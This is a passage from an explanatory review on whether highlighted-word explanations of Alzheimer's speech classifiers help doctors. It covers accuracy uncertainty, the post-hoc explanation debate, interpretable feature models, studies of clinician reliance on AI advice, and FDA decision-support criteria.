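Researchers could measure the factor directly by collecting positive results from people whose diagnosis they know, showing doctors the highlights without the diagnosis, and counting how often the doctors find them convincing among the true positives and among the false positives. They would need roughly 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80%, but only about a dozen of each for a difference between 80% and 30%.

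The usual test set yields fewer than a dozen false positives. Novikova's BERT model produced three on the ADReSS test speakers. If doctors found the highlighted words convincing in one of those three cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of false positives with convincing highlights would run from 1% to 91%.

*Advancing Alzheimer Disease Prediction With Large Language Model–Based Linguistic Feature Analysis* (2026) evaluated explanations of correct labels only. Its system uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to rate a transcript on four named features and give written reasons. Two neurologists compared its explanations for 54 people with those of an earlier GPT-4 system, without knowing which system had written which, and preferred the new ones in 89 of 108 comparisons.

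Both systems had classified all 54 people correctly. The researchers chose these cases to compare the two systems fairly, which is reasonable, but it means we can't tell whether the neurologists would have found the explanation of a wrong label less convincing. Adding the errors would have helped only a little. In the run the researchers used to test the parts of their system, the reported specificity of 97.22% means that the system labelled 35 of 36 controls correctly, with one false positive.

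### How uncertain the accuracy is

The example treated sensitivity and specificity as known. For classifiers of Alzheimer's transcripts they are known only roughly, and Kurdi's results show why.

Kurdi computed 55 measures of word structure, such as the share of words with suffixes, the average length of nouns and the use of the past tense. He ranked 48 of them in four ways and, for each ranking, tried seven types of classifier with every possible number of top-ranked measures, giving 1,344 configurations. He trained each on the 108 ADReSS training speakers and tested it on the other 48 speakers. The best configuration had an F1 of 0.854, averaged over the two classes, while the median was 0.67.

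He also chose a configuration from the slightly larger set of measures without looking at the test speakers. He used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the training data and tests it on the rest. The chosen model's F1 on the test speakers was 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.473 to 0.750). The last column of the table is calculated for a population in which 10% have the disease.

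| How Kurdi chose the model | Patients labelled AD (of 24) | Controls labelled AD (of 24) | F1 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result on the test speakers | 20 | 3 | 0.854 | 43% |
| Cross-validation on the training speakers | 14 | 8 | 0.624 | 16% |

Kurdi acknowledges the difference and calls the higher figure an optimistic upper bound. With 1,344 attempts on 48 people, some configuration was bound to suit those people. The lower figure is the better guide to a new patient, and its interval includes 0.5, about the score expected from random guessing. A positive result from that model would raise the doctor's estimate from 10% to 16%.

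The small number of speakers would be a problem even if Kurdi had tried only one configuration. Labelling 21 of 24 controls correctly is compatible with a true specificity anywhere from 68% to 97%. If the sensitivity is 83%, that range means the positive predictive value at 10% prevalence could be anywhere from 22% to 77%. A doctor would probably handle a patient quite differently at 22% than at 77%.

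Results also vary by chance with the random seed, a number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Kurdi fine-tuned BERT with five seeds and got F1 scores from 0.79 to 0.83. All five versions were tested on the same 48 people, so this narrow range doesn't show how much the scores would vary with a different sample. An accuracy of 80% on 48 people has a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 90%.

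Another model, which combined BERT with the word-structure measures, scored between 0.63 and 0.87 depending on the seed, a difference of about 11 of the 48 speakers. For those people, one version of the model would give the right label and another the wrong one, and each version could highlight words to support its label.

All of these figures come from speakers who resemble the training speakers. When Kurdi applied the models to 291 recordings of people with mild cognitive impairment and controls from another collection, fine-tuned BERT's F1 fell to 0.56. A drop was to be expected because the impairment was milder and the speaking tasks were different. But memory clinics also see many people with mild impairment, and a classifier that performs poorly on them isn't much use there.

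### Whether to validate instead of explaining

If the probability of disease depends mostly on the classifier's accuracy, perhaps doctors should ask for better trials instead of better explanations. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue roughly this in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They distinguish interpretable models, which a person can follow directly, from explainable models, which are opaque and need a second algorithm to approximate them and produce reasons after the fact.

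Babic and colleagues object mainly that the reasons given for a model's output may not be what produced it. A doctor who reads these reasons gets what they call "ersatz understanding", the false impression of knowing how the model works. They add that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation, and that people tend to turn explanations into stories that fit what they already believe. They want regulators to put more weight on well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and less on whether anyone can explain the system.

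This criticism applies more to LIME than to leave-one-out, which doesn't approximate the classifier with a second model. It applies most to the probe of Jiang and colleagues, because that probe wasn't even trained on the classifier's outputs.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a direct reply published in the *Hastings Center Report*, accepts that these explanations are approximations but argues that they can still improve a doctor's working understanding of a system, make doctor and system more accurate together, and help the doctor justify a decision. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, quotes a related argument that an imperfect explanation of a model could still be genuine. The ideal gas law, for example, is false of every real gas but helps people understand how gases behave.

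The analogy is a good answer to the complaint that explanations are approximate. But engineers can rely on the gas law because they know where it fails, for instance at high pressure. A doctor reading a highlighted transcript usually doesn't know when the highlights are likely to be wrong. A study can also test the claim about accuracy. For a single positive result, the claim depends on how often the highlights are convincing in true positives relative to false positives.

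Babic and colleagues still think approximate explanations can give researchers ideas to test, and they suggest letting users request outputs for changed inputs. The woman's doctor could replace "thing" with "stool" and run the classifier again, without needing a second algorithm to explain it. If the probability hardly changes, the doctor learns that this replacement has little effect on the classifier's output, but not whether the woman is ill.

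### Trusting a reliable classifier without an explanation

Medicine often does without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. A plausible explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would prevent cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. These examples support the view that a doctor should care more about how often a method succeeds than about why.

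Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a doctor can have good reason to believe a medical algorithm's result if the algorithm is reliable, even if nobody can follow how it produced the result. They call this theory computational reliabilism.

They also argue that explanations don't solve the problem of opacity. Suppose algorithm A is opaque, and a second algorithm P displays which variables A used. We have to trust that P describes A correctly, and P may be just as hard to follow. P could have left out an important variable, and the person looking at its attractive heat map wouldn't know.

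The argument is sound within its limits, but we can check P without following its workings. If P highlights a word, we can edit that word and see whether A's output changes. We can also count how often P's highlights are convincing for correct and for incorrect labels. By Durán and Jongsma's standard, an explanation method that did well in such tests would deserve some trust too, even if nobody understood how it worked.

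A harder problem for their view is choosing the group of people for whom the classifier must be reliable. The same classifier can be reliable for healthy volunteers and people with obvious dementia, but unreliable for patients at a memory clinic. The woman belongs to many groups: people of her age, people with her schooling, people who speak English as a second language. Researchers may not have measured the classifier's accuracy in any of them. High accuracy on the original data can also come from a shortcut, such as relying on Ellie's questions in the depression interviews. An explanation helped researchers find that shortcut without first misdiagnosing new patients.

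Knowing how reliable a classifier is may also not be enough to justify a diagnosis. In the illustrative case, the doctor knows the classifier's sensitivity and specificity exactly, but they justify only the belief that the woman has a 32% chance of having Alzheimer's disease. That is a reason for more tests, and it would be a mistake to tell her she has the disease. A reliabilist can accept this and ask for larger trials with the right patients. For now, though, estimates as uncertain as Kurdi's give a reliabilist little basis for judging whether a diagnosis is justified.

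Durán and Jongsma themselves hold that a doctor's justified belief in a result is "necessary but not sufficient" to justify acting on it. The doctor still has to consider what the patient wants and what treatment is likely to achieve. In *Response to our reviewers*, they write that several commentators worried about the merits of reliability as an alternative to transparency.

### Building the classifier from named features

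Another solution is to avoid opaque models. Durán and Jongsma report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants to exclude black-box algorithms from sensitive fields such as medicine. If a classifier adds up a few measured features, the calculation itself is the explanation, so the explanation must be faithful.

The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Babic and colleagues think this is likely for images and genetic sequences, but much less likely when the data consist of a limited number of meaningful features. Transcripts could fall into either category, since researchers can give a network the raw text or turn it into features such as sentence length. For some decisions, such as who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, Babic and colleagues would prefer an interpretable model even if it were less accurate.

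Heitz, Schneider and Langer (2024) provide a fairly good test in *Linguistic Features Extracted by GPT-4 Improve Alzheimer's Disease Detection*. They computed 40 established language features from the ADReSS transcripts, such as average word length and the share of adverbs. They also asked GPT-4 to score each transcript from 1 to 7 on five further features, including word-finding difficulties and impoverished vocabulary. A random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees, predicted the diagnosis from these features. For comparison, they fine-tuned a GPT model directly on the transcripts.

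| Model | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Five GPT-4 features | 0.767 | 0.683–0.838 |
| 40 established features | 0.885 | 0.829–0.934 |
| Fine-tuned GPT | 0.886 | 0.831–0.936 |
| All 45 features | 0.931 | 0.890–0.962 |

The established features did as well as the fine-tuned model, and all the features together scored higher. At least on this dataset, using named features didn't reduce accuracy.

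The resulting model may still not be interpretable. Although a doctor can understand a feature such as "impoverished vocabulary: 4", no one can follow 500 trees voting on 45 features. Heitz and colleagues needed Shapley values to find out which features mattered, and these are the kind of after-the-fact explanation that Rudin's proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

The scores also come from an opaque model. Heitz and colleagues checked one of the five scores against human judgement. A psychologist and a speech therapist rated every speaker's word-finding difficulties, and their agreement with each other was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.53, although it saw only the transcripts and they also heard the recordings. GPT-4 did respectably, but two experts can disagree quite a lot about the score. The scores hardly changed when the researchers reworded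 the instructions or used another random seed, but stable scores can still measure the wrong thing every time.

How impaired the speaker seems overall may influence all five of GPT-4's scores. Its instructions would encourage this, because they introduce the features as indicators of Alzheimer's dementia. In an example from Heitz and colleagues, GPT-4 gave a patient 2 for semantic paraphasias, the use of a wrong but related word such as "oven" for "sink". The score should have been 1 based on the reason GPT-4 gave, which was "no clear evidence of semantic paraphasias, but some difficulty in expression".

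A single example proves little, but the idea is easy to test. Researchers could edit a healthy speaker's transcript to include several wrong words while keeping it fluent and grammatical, then have GPT-4 score both versions. If the scores for vocabulary and grammar rise along with the score for paraphasias, the scores aren't separate measurements, despite their different names.

In *Advancing Alzheimer Disease Prediction With Large Language Model–Based Linguistic Feature Analysis*, the named features are connected even less directly to the final decision. GPT-4 scores readability, fluency, richness of detail and the mention of key items in the picture, and explains each score. Another model converts the explanations into 1,536 numbers and the transcript into another 1,536. A neural network then predicts the diagnosis from all 3,072 numbers, none of which is labelled as the fluency that the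 doctor reads about.

The study trained the network on the explanations and the transcripts separately and tested it on 71 people, 35 of them patients. The F1 was 57.7% with the explanations alone, 77.4% with the transcript alone and 91.5% with both. So the explanations, which the neurologists liked, were by themselves only a little better than guessing. Adding them to the transcript improved the result a lot, which suggests that they contain useful information in some form. But when the network uses both, a reader can't tell from the explanations how much they contributed to the diagnosis.

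The four scores might have worked better as plain numbers. Across the 237 people in the full dataset, patients and controls differed on each score by 1.1 to 1.2 standard deviations. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a cut-off on one of them, which a doctor could apply by hand, would label about 71% of people correctly. That would be more than the network trained on the explanations got right.

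Kurdi's measures come closest to Rudin's ideal, because fixed rules and a grammar-tagging program compute them without any language model. But a named feature can still be misleading. The program flagged 109 grammatical errors of word form in the 156 transcripts. Kurdi checked the transcripts by hand and found that only about one in ten of these were real, and that the program had missed 17 of the 27 real errors. A high "error" score therefore usually meant that the software had misread the sentence. The other measures were much better, with about 90% of the checked labels for tense and word parts correct.

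Kurdi also tested a plain logistic regression on 38 of the measures. It multiplies each measure by a weight and adds up the results, so a doctor could see exactly how it reached every label, although some measures overlap so much that their individual weights mean little. It detected 11 of the 24 patients and mislabelled 7 of the 24 controls. At 10% prevalence, a positive result would raise the probability of disease to only 15%, which is too low to justify a diagnosis even with a perfectly faithful explanation.

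Kurdi argues that fine-tuned BERT didn't outperform word structure alone, but he relies on the 0.85 he got by choosing the best of 1,344 configurations on the test speakers. His BERT models had no such advantage, so the 0.62 is a fairer comparison for their 0.80. Word structure is only one aspect of language, however, and the broader set of features used by Heitz and colleagues performed no worse than the fine-tuned model. Rudin's proposal therefore looks realistic for transcripts, provided that researchers use enough kinds of features, check that each measures what it is named for, and combine them in a model that people can read. Such a model would show what its output depended on, but the doctor would still need evidence that the output is right about this patient.

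### Reasons a patient can dispute

A diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease can affect whether a person drives, works or manages her own money. Some people therefore think that patients and doctors are owed reasons they can contest, however accurate the classifier is. The moral argument for this, which is separate from the question of legal rights, starts from how we treat human experts. When a specialist gives a surprising opinion, the family doctor can ask him whether he considered the patient's hearing loss, and expects an answer.

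Highlighted words seem to offer something similar. The woman could point out that she said "thing" because she had forgotten her glasses and couldn't make out the stool. This is relevant, and no one would have asked about it if the label had come without an explanation.

But she may be disputing the wrong reason. Suppose the classifier relied mostly on how short her description was, and the attribution method assigned some of that effect to the word "thing". Her doctor accepts the point about the glasses and corrects the word to "stool", but the probability falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. She has refuted the reason she was shown, but the classifier still relies mostly on the shortness of her description. For patients to contest the reasons behind a label, the explanation has to be faithful to what the classifier used, and ideally they should be able to see how the result changes when they make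 a correction.

Even faithful highlights may not give a patient what she needs. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests. A patient is likely to want to know how often the test is wrong for people like her and what else could account for the way she spoke, but the highlighted words don't answer either question. Explanations can also make objections less likely. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that they can make wrong predictions harder to recognise, and warns that doctors may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

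The doctor owes the patient a justification of the doctor's own decision, and the patient can dispute that justification even if the classifier is opaque. The doctor can tell her three things, each of which she can question: that about one in three people with this result has the disease, that this figure comes from people somewhat different from her, and that the transcript can't distinguish Alzheimer's disease from several other conditions.

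She can also ask for a test that doesn't depend on the transcript. If that test had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, a positive result would raise the probability from 32% to 81%, and a negative one would lower it to 5%. This assumes the two tests' errors are independent, which is more plausible for a blood test than for a second look at the same words.

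## What clinicians do when they are shown an explanation

Highlighted words could still protect patients if doctors used them to catch the classifier's mistakes, for example by overruling a label that rested on animal names. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of their models as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The most informative experiments so far on whether this review works come from outside dementia research.

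### A model that was wrong on purpose

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the idea in an online survey of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read nine short cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

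The clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, to measure their own accuracy. The next six cases came with a model's ratings of the three diagnoses. Three of these used a standard model, and the other three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation along with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone. In the ninth case, the advice came from a hypothetical colleague.

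The explanations were heatmaps over the X-ray, not highlighted words. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs. In an interview in The Hospitalist, Jabbour said the team considered these explanations obvious and expected participants to notice that something was wrong with the model.

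| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps could therefore have reversed more than half of the accuracy loss caused by the model, or made it slightly worse. Clinicians who saw them were still clearly less accurate than with no AI at all, so the heatmaps were not enough to make up for the model's bias, though the study doesn't prove they were useless.

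The biased model mainly lowered clinicians' specificity, meaning they more often diagnosed conditions that the patients didn't have. A false "Alzheimer's disease" label would be the same kind of error.

Words might work better. Most of these clinicians were not radiologists, and a coloured patch over a collarbone takes more interpretation than the words "dog, cat, horse". They were also fairly young (median age 34) and were answering a survey, with no real patient at stake. But the heatmap showed the mistake about as clearly as a heatmap can, and a shortcut in a transcript will often be harder to spot.

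If clinicians can't spot bad advice, the software could withhold it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three conditions. Where the model was wrong, its predictions lowered the accuracy of treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. Replacing the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated. The message seems to have influenced them even though they had to confirm, before seeing it, that it meant the model might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition.

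### When explanations help

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises two more favourable studies. Gaube and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly. Prinster and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with explanations that compared it to typical examples. The second result shows that the format of an explanation matters, but not that either format is better than no explanation.

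Several apparent successes of explanations may be due to the AI's advice alone. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants detected 10% of infections with a standard prediction rule and 60% to 62% with AI advice. Along with the advice, one group saw how much each feature contributed, one saw similar cases, and one saw only figures on the AI's performance. The three groups did about equally well, so the improvement probably came from the advice rather than the explanations.

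The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons assessed 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

The best evidence that explanations help would come from a study that deliberately mixes correct and incorrect advice. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one such study, in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance, counting both the correct recommendations they accepted and the incorrect ones they rejected.

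However, a combined score can rise when people follow correct advice more often but don't get better at overriding incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations also increased appropriate reliance overall. But participants overrode incorrect advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice.

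Simple arithmetic shows how this can pass for better judgement. Suppose doctors accept 70% of a classifier's labels whether or not they are right, and an explanation raises this to 80%. A doctor decides correctly by accepting a right label or rejecting a wrong one:

share of correct decisions = (share of labels that are right × share accepted) + (share that are wrong × share rejected)

| Share of labels that are right | Correct decisions without explanation | Correct decisions with explanation |
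|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 68% |
| 32% | 43% | 39% |

In both rows, the explanation leaves the doctors no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. It seems to help in the first row because most of the labels are right. The second row uses the share of positive results that are correct in the memory-clinic example, and the same explanation does harm there. A trial on a dataset where the classifier does well could therefore give a misleading impression of what would happen in a clinic.

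### Explanations in words

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that doctors can read. They gave 16 written questions to each of 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from the sources it cited. They rated whether each source supported the model's answer, and could then change their own answer.

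Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Nobody saw the answers without citations, so we can't tell how much the citations contributed. The more useful results come from two measures that separate good reliance from bad:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers that physicians corrected / cases where the physician was wrong and the model right

relative self-reliance = right answers that physicians kept / cases where the physician was right and the model wrong

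The physicians scored 64.3% and 64.6%, where perfect judgement would give 100% on both, so they were not simply deferring to the model. But the results depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported the model's answer.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the model | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: corrected the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
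| Physician right, model wrong: kept the answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

In the lower left cell, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and the comparison isn't randomised. Physicians who already suspected the model was right may have been more inclined to see support in its sources.

The citations did contain useful information. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and by majority vote, about 85% of the model's correct answers and 46% of its incorrect ones had at least one supportive citation (calculated from the reported percentages). A supportive citation was about 1.9 times as common with a correct answer as with an incorrect one. A convincing explanation is therefore evidence that the answer is correct, but too weak to justify the confidence many physicians placed in it.

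Unsupportive citations seemed to make the physicians more cautious, unlike the odd heatmaps in the X-ray study. One possible reason is that Chanda and colleagues made the physicians judge every citation before giving a final answer. Another is that recognizing an irrelevant passage is easier than interpreting a heatmap.

Experience may help too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, some of which used explanations written by a language model. Lay participants deferred more to the AI when they saw explanations, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. The paper also concludes from earlier research that nearly all kinds of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give AI advice, but don't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

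### Doctors' opinions of explanations of speech

Research on speech and cognitive decline has mostly asked clinicians what they think of explanations. *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026) is closest to the highlighted transcripts at issue here. It shows a map of each word's SHAP value above a written report on the patient's language. Two primary care physicians reviewed the interpretations for 70 people without knowing the diagnosis or the model's label. But the researchers chose only cases that the model had classified correctly, so the physicians had no misclassifications to catch. Five other doctors took part in a usability study that asked about perceived impact on diagnosis.

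In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (2026), eight speech-language pathologists rated how much they agreed with a language model's explanations for ten DementiaBank transcripts. They could see each speaker's diagnosis and cognitive test score. A rater who already knows that a speaker has dementia may agree that a vague sentence is a sign of it when they otherwise would not have.

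In *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (2026), five neurologists scored explanations for all 327 test samples from two Chinese datasets, not just the successes, on clinical relevance and "evidence faithfulness". They could listen to the recording and read the transcript, so they could check whether an explanation described the speech correctly, but not whether the model had used the features mentioned in the explanation.

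None of these evaluations compared diagnoses made with and without the explanation. They can help developers remove nonsense from the explanations, but they do not show whether doctors make fewer mistakes when they see highlighted words.

### What people expect dementia to sound like

Readers judge an explanation partly by what they already believe about the disease. Peled-Cohen, Zadok and colleagues (2025), in *Dementia Through Different Eyes*, measured some of these beliefs by asking 27 people without clinical training, mostly students, to guess whether speakers were healthy or had dementia. The speakers' 514 Cookie Theft descriptions came from the Pitt corpus. Ten people judged each description, and the majority answer counted as the group's judgment. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) did the same task.

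The researchers then coded each text for yes-or-no features, such as whether the speaker mentioned the girl, and fitted a logistic regression to each set of judgements and to the clinical diagnosis. The table gives odds ratios calculated from the regression coefficients. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of a "dementia" label double when the feature is present and the other features stay the same. A dash means the feature was not significant in that regression.

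| Feature of the description | Clinical diagnosis | Human readers | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly vague words | 3.0 | 1.8 | 19 |
| Mostly short sentences | 1.8 | 0.56 | – |
| Mentions the girl | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Mentions the mother | 0.23 | 0.47 | – |
| Mentions the weather or season | 0.21 | – | – |
| Joking or laughing | 2.5 | – | 2.3 |
| Many fillers, false starts and broken sentences | – | – | 8.7 |

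The human readers and the language models all treated vague words as a sign of dementia, and these words were in fact associated with the diagnosis. Short sentences were also more common with a diagnosis of dementia, but the human readers took them as a sign that a speaker was healthy. The language models relied heavily on disfluencies (fillers, false starts and broken sentences), which had no significant link with the diagnosis once the regression took the other features into account. Disfluencies were associated with dementia when considered alone, so the models had some basis for using them but gave them too much weight.

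People also did not identify well the cues they had used. Of the 18 readers who described how they had decided, ten mentioned repeated ideas and seven mentioned disfluencies, but neither feature significantly predicted the group's judgements.

These results are limited because the readers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, and the features explained little of their judgements. None of the readers were native English speakers. GPT-4o both labelled the features and served as one of the three judges, which may have made the language models' judgements look more systematic than they were. Doctors would probably have done better than students, though they also have expectations about how dementia sounds.

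A highlight can persuade a doctor simply by matching what she already believes. Suppose she believes that hesitation is a sign of Alzheimer's disease, and the explanation highlights `&-uh`. Her belief makes the highlight seem like independent confirmation of the label. She would find it just as convincing if the speaker were a healthy person who says "uh" a lot, or if the classifier were like Novikova's, which was no less accurate without the fillers.

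Expectations can also lead a reader to reject a correct label. Someone who shares the human readers' view of short sentences might see "Boy on stool. Water running." highlighted and conclude that the classifier had mistaken a concise description for a symptom.

When a language model writes the explanation, its learned associations also affect the result. A model that strongly associates disfluencies with dementia may mention them whenever it has to justify a dementia label, regardless of what the classifier relied on. The doctor and the language model could then agree because both learned the same stereotype.

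Some of the strongest cues in the table are things patients leave out. Mentioning the mother cut the odds of a dementia diagnosis to about a quarter, but when a patient doesn't mention her, the program has no word to highlight. It will highlight words the patient did say instead, and a reader looking for familiar signs may find some among them.

### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

Studies of explanations measure three outcomes. Trust is how much clinicians say, usually on a questionnaire, that they rely on a system or believe in it. Agreement is how often their decisions match its output. Accuracy is how often their decisions match the patient's actual condition.

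Clinicians' trust in AI advice doesn't always match how accurate they are or whether they follow the advice. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 healthcare professionals make breast cancer decisions with AI support. When the system displayed high confidence scores, the professionals trusted it more, relied on it too much and became less accurate. Gaube and colleagues found in 2021 that clinicians who express scepticism about AI advice may follow it anyway, so low trust on a questionnaire doesn't guarantee independent judgement.

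A systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, cited in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found that clear and clinically relevant explanations can increase clinicians' trust, while confusing ones can have no effect or lower it. Lower trust would be a good result if clinicians had been trusting the classifier too much.

To support clinical use, a study must measure whether clinicians make correct decisions, and report the results separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong. It should also measure trust and agreement, which help explain why decisions got better or worse. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, found only five studies that measured all three. Time also matters, because clinicians may have little to spare for reading explanations.

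To test highlighted transcripts, researchers should show one group of doctors the classifier's label alone and another group the label with the highlights. A third group should diagnose without the classifier, which would show whether either version helps. Doctors in the first two groups should record a diagnosis before and after seeing the output, so that the researchers can calculate both kinds of reliance.

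The sample also needs to include many cases that the classifier gets wrong. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physician was right and the model was wrong in only 48 of 736 decisions, too few to measure precisely how well physicians resist bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues solved this problem by using a biased model in half of the AI-assisted cases.

Researchers could also test whether it matters which words are highlighted. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the contributions among the features in ten cases and showed clinicians these faulty explanations without telling them. Researchers could do the same with a transcript by moving the colours to other words of the same kind. If doctors accept the label just as often with the shuffled colours, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather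 than to which words it highlights.

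## Conditions for relying on explanations in clinical use

Diagnosing a patient is the most demanding use of highlighted words. Developers can also use them to look for faults in a classifier before release, clinics to notice that something has changed after release, and family doctors to decide whether to refer a patient to a specialist. A wrong explanation does much more harm in some of these uses than in others, so each needs different evidence.

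### Four uses and the evidence for each

An audit before release can use a fairly unreliable explanation, because the developer can test what it suggests. If the highlights suggest that a classifier relies on animal names, for example, she can delete those names and run the classifier again. A wrong suggestion wastes only an afternoon. The word maps that exposed Ellie's revealing questions in the depression interviews were useful in this way. An audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because developers can easily miss a shortcut that looks like a symptom.

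Attributions can help a clinic monitor the classifier once it is in use. A firm diagnosis can take months, so the clinic may not notice for a while that the classifier has become less accurate, but attributions are available immediately. If short sentences get twice their usual share of the attribution in the week after the clinic updates its speech-recognition software, the clinic should compare a few transcripts with the recordings.

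Tracking words' average attributions each month only works if the clinic keeps the classifier, the attribution method and its settings the same, since retraining with another random seed can change the highlighted words even when the patients haven't changed. The clinic also has to expect false alarms. If it tracks 100 words and investigates any whose average attribution falls outside its usual 95% range, about five will fall outside it each month by chance.

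For a referral, the label matters more than the highlights. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 32% of those with a positive result had the disease, compared with 2% (15 of 735) of those with a negative result. That difference is a good reason to send people with a positive result for further tests, and the doctor doesn't need to know which words mattered. Highlights might help doctors refer more of the right people, but a trial would have to show that.

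A diagnosis needs far more evidence, and a highlighted transcript should have to meet at least the standard expected of other tests. A blood test that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2026 gives an idea of that standard. According to HealthDay's *FDA Clears Blood Test for Alzheimer Disease* (2026), the maker tested PrecivityAD2 on 1,142 adults with signs or symptoms of cognitive decline. Of those with a positive result, 97.6% had amyloid according to a brain scan or spinal fluid test. The test gave 17.3% of participants a "likely positive" result, which was right 77.3% of the time. Doctors are still meant to use it alongside a clinical assessment, and not for screening or as a diagnosis alone.

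The table lists the conditions for each use. Those marked "Inference" follow from the experiments on faithfulness, shortcuts and doctors' decisions, not from a published standard.

| Evidence | Audit before release | Monitoring | Referral | Grounds for a diagnosis | Origin of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness tests | Edit each suspected cue | Edit any cue whose change would lead to action | Essential if the doctor sees highlights | Essential, including edits to this patient's transcript | Inference |
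| Stability across seeds and methods | Useful, though one method's lead is worth checking | Essential | Essential if the doctor sees highlights | Essential | Inference |
| Checks for shortcuts | The purpose of the audit | Repeat after any change of site, test or software | Essential | Essential | Inference, except that the FDA asks about the independence of training and validation data |
| Accuracy in the intended population | Not needed to find faults | Track as diagnoses arrive | Essential | Essential | FDA guidance, STARD-AI and the EU's AI Act |
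| Measured benefit to decisions | Not needed | Not needed | Essential if the highlights are supposed to help | Essential | Inference, though DECIDE-AI asks how users responded |

The published conditions are mostly about the classifier's accuracy and what its maker discloses about it, and much less about whether an explanation is true.

### The American test: can a doctor review the basis?

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a program's reasoning can affect whether the program counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software escapes that category, and so the FDA's oversight of devices, only if it meets all four of these criteria:

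1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a system that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it when deciding about an individual patient.

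The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows which products the agency means to pursue.

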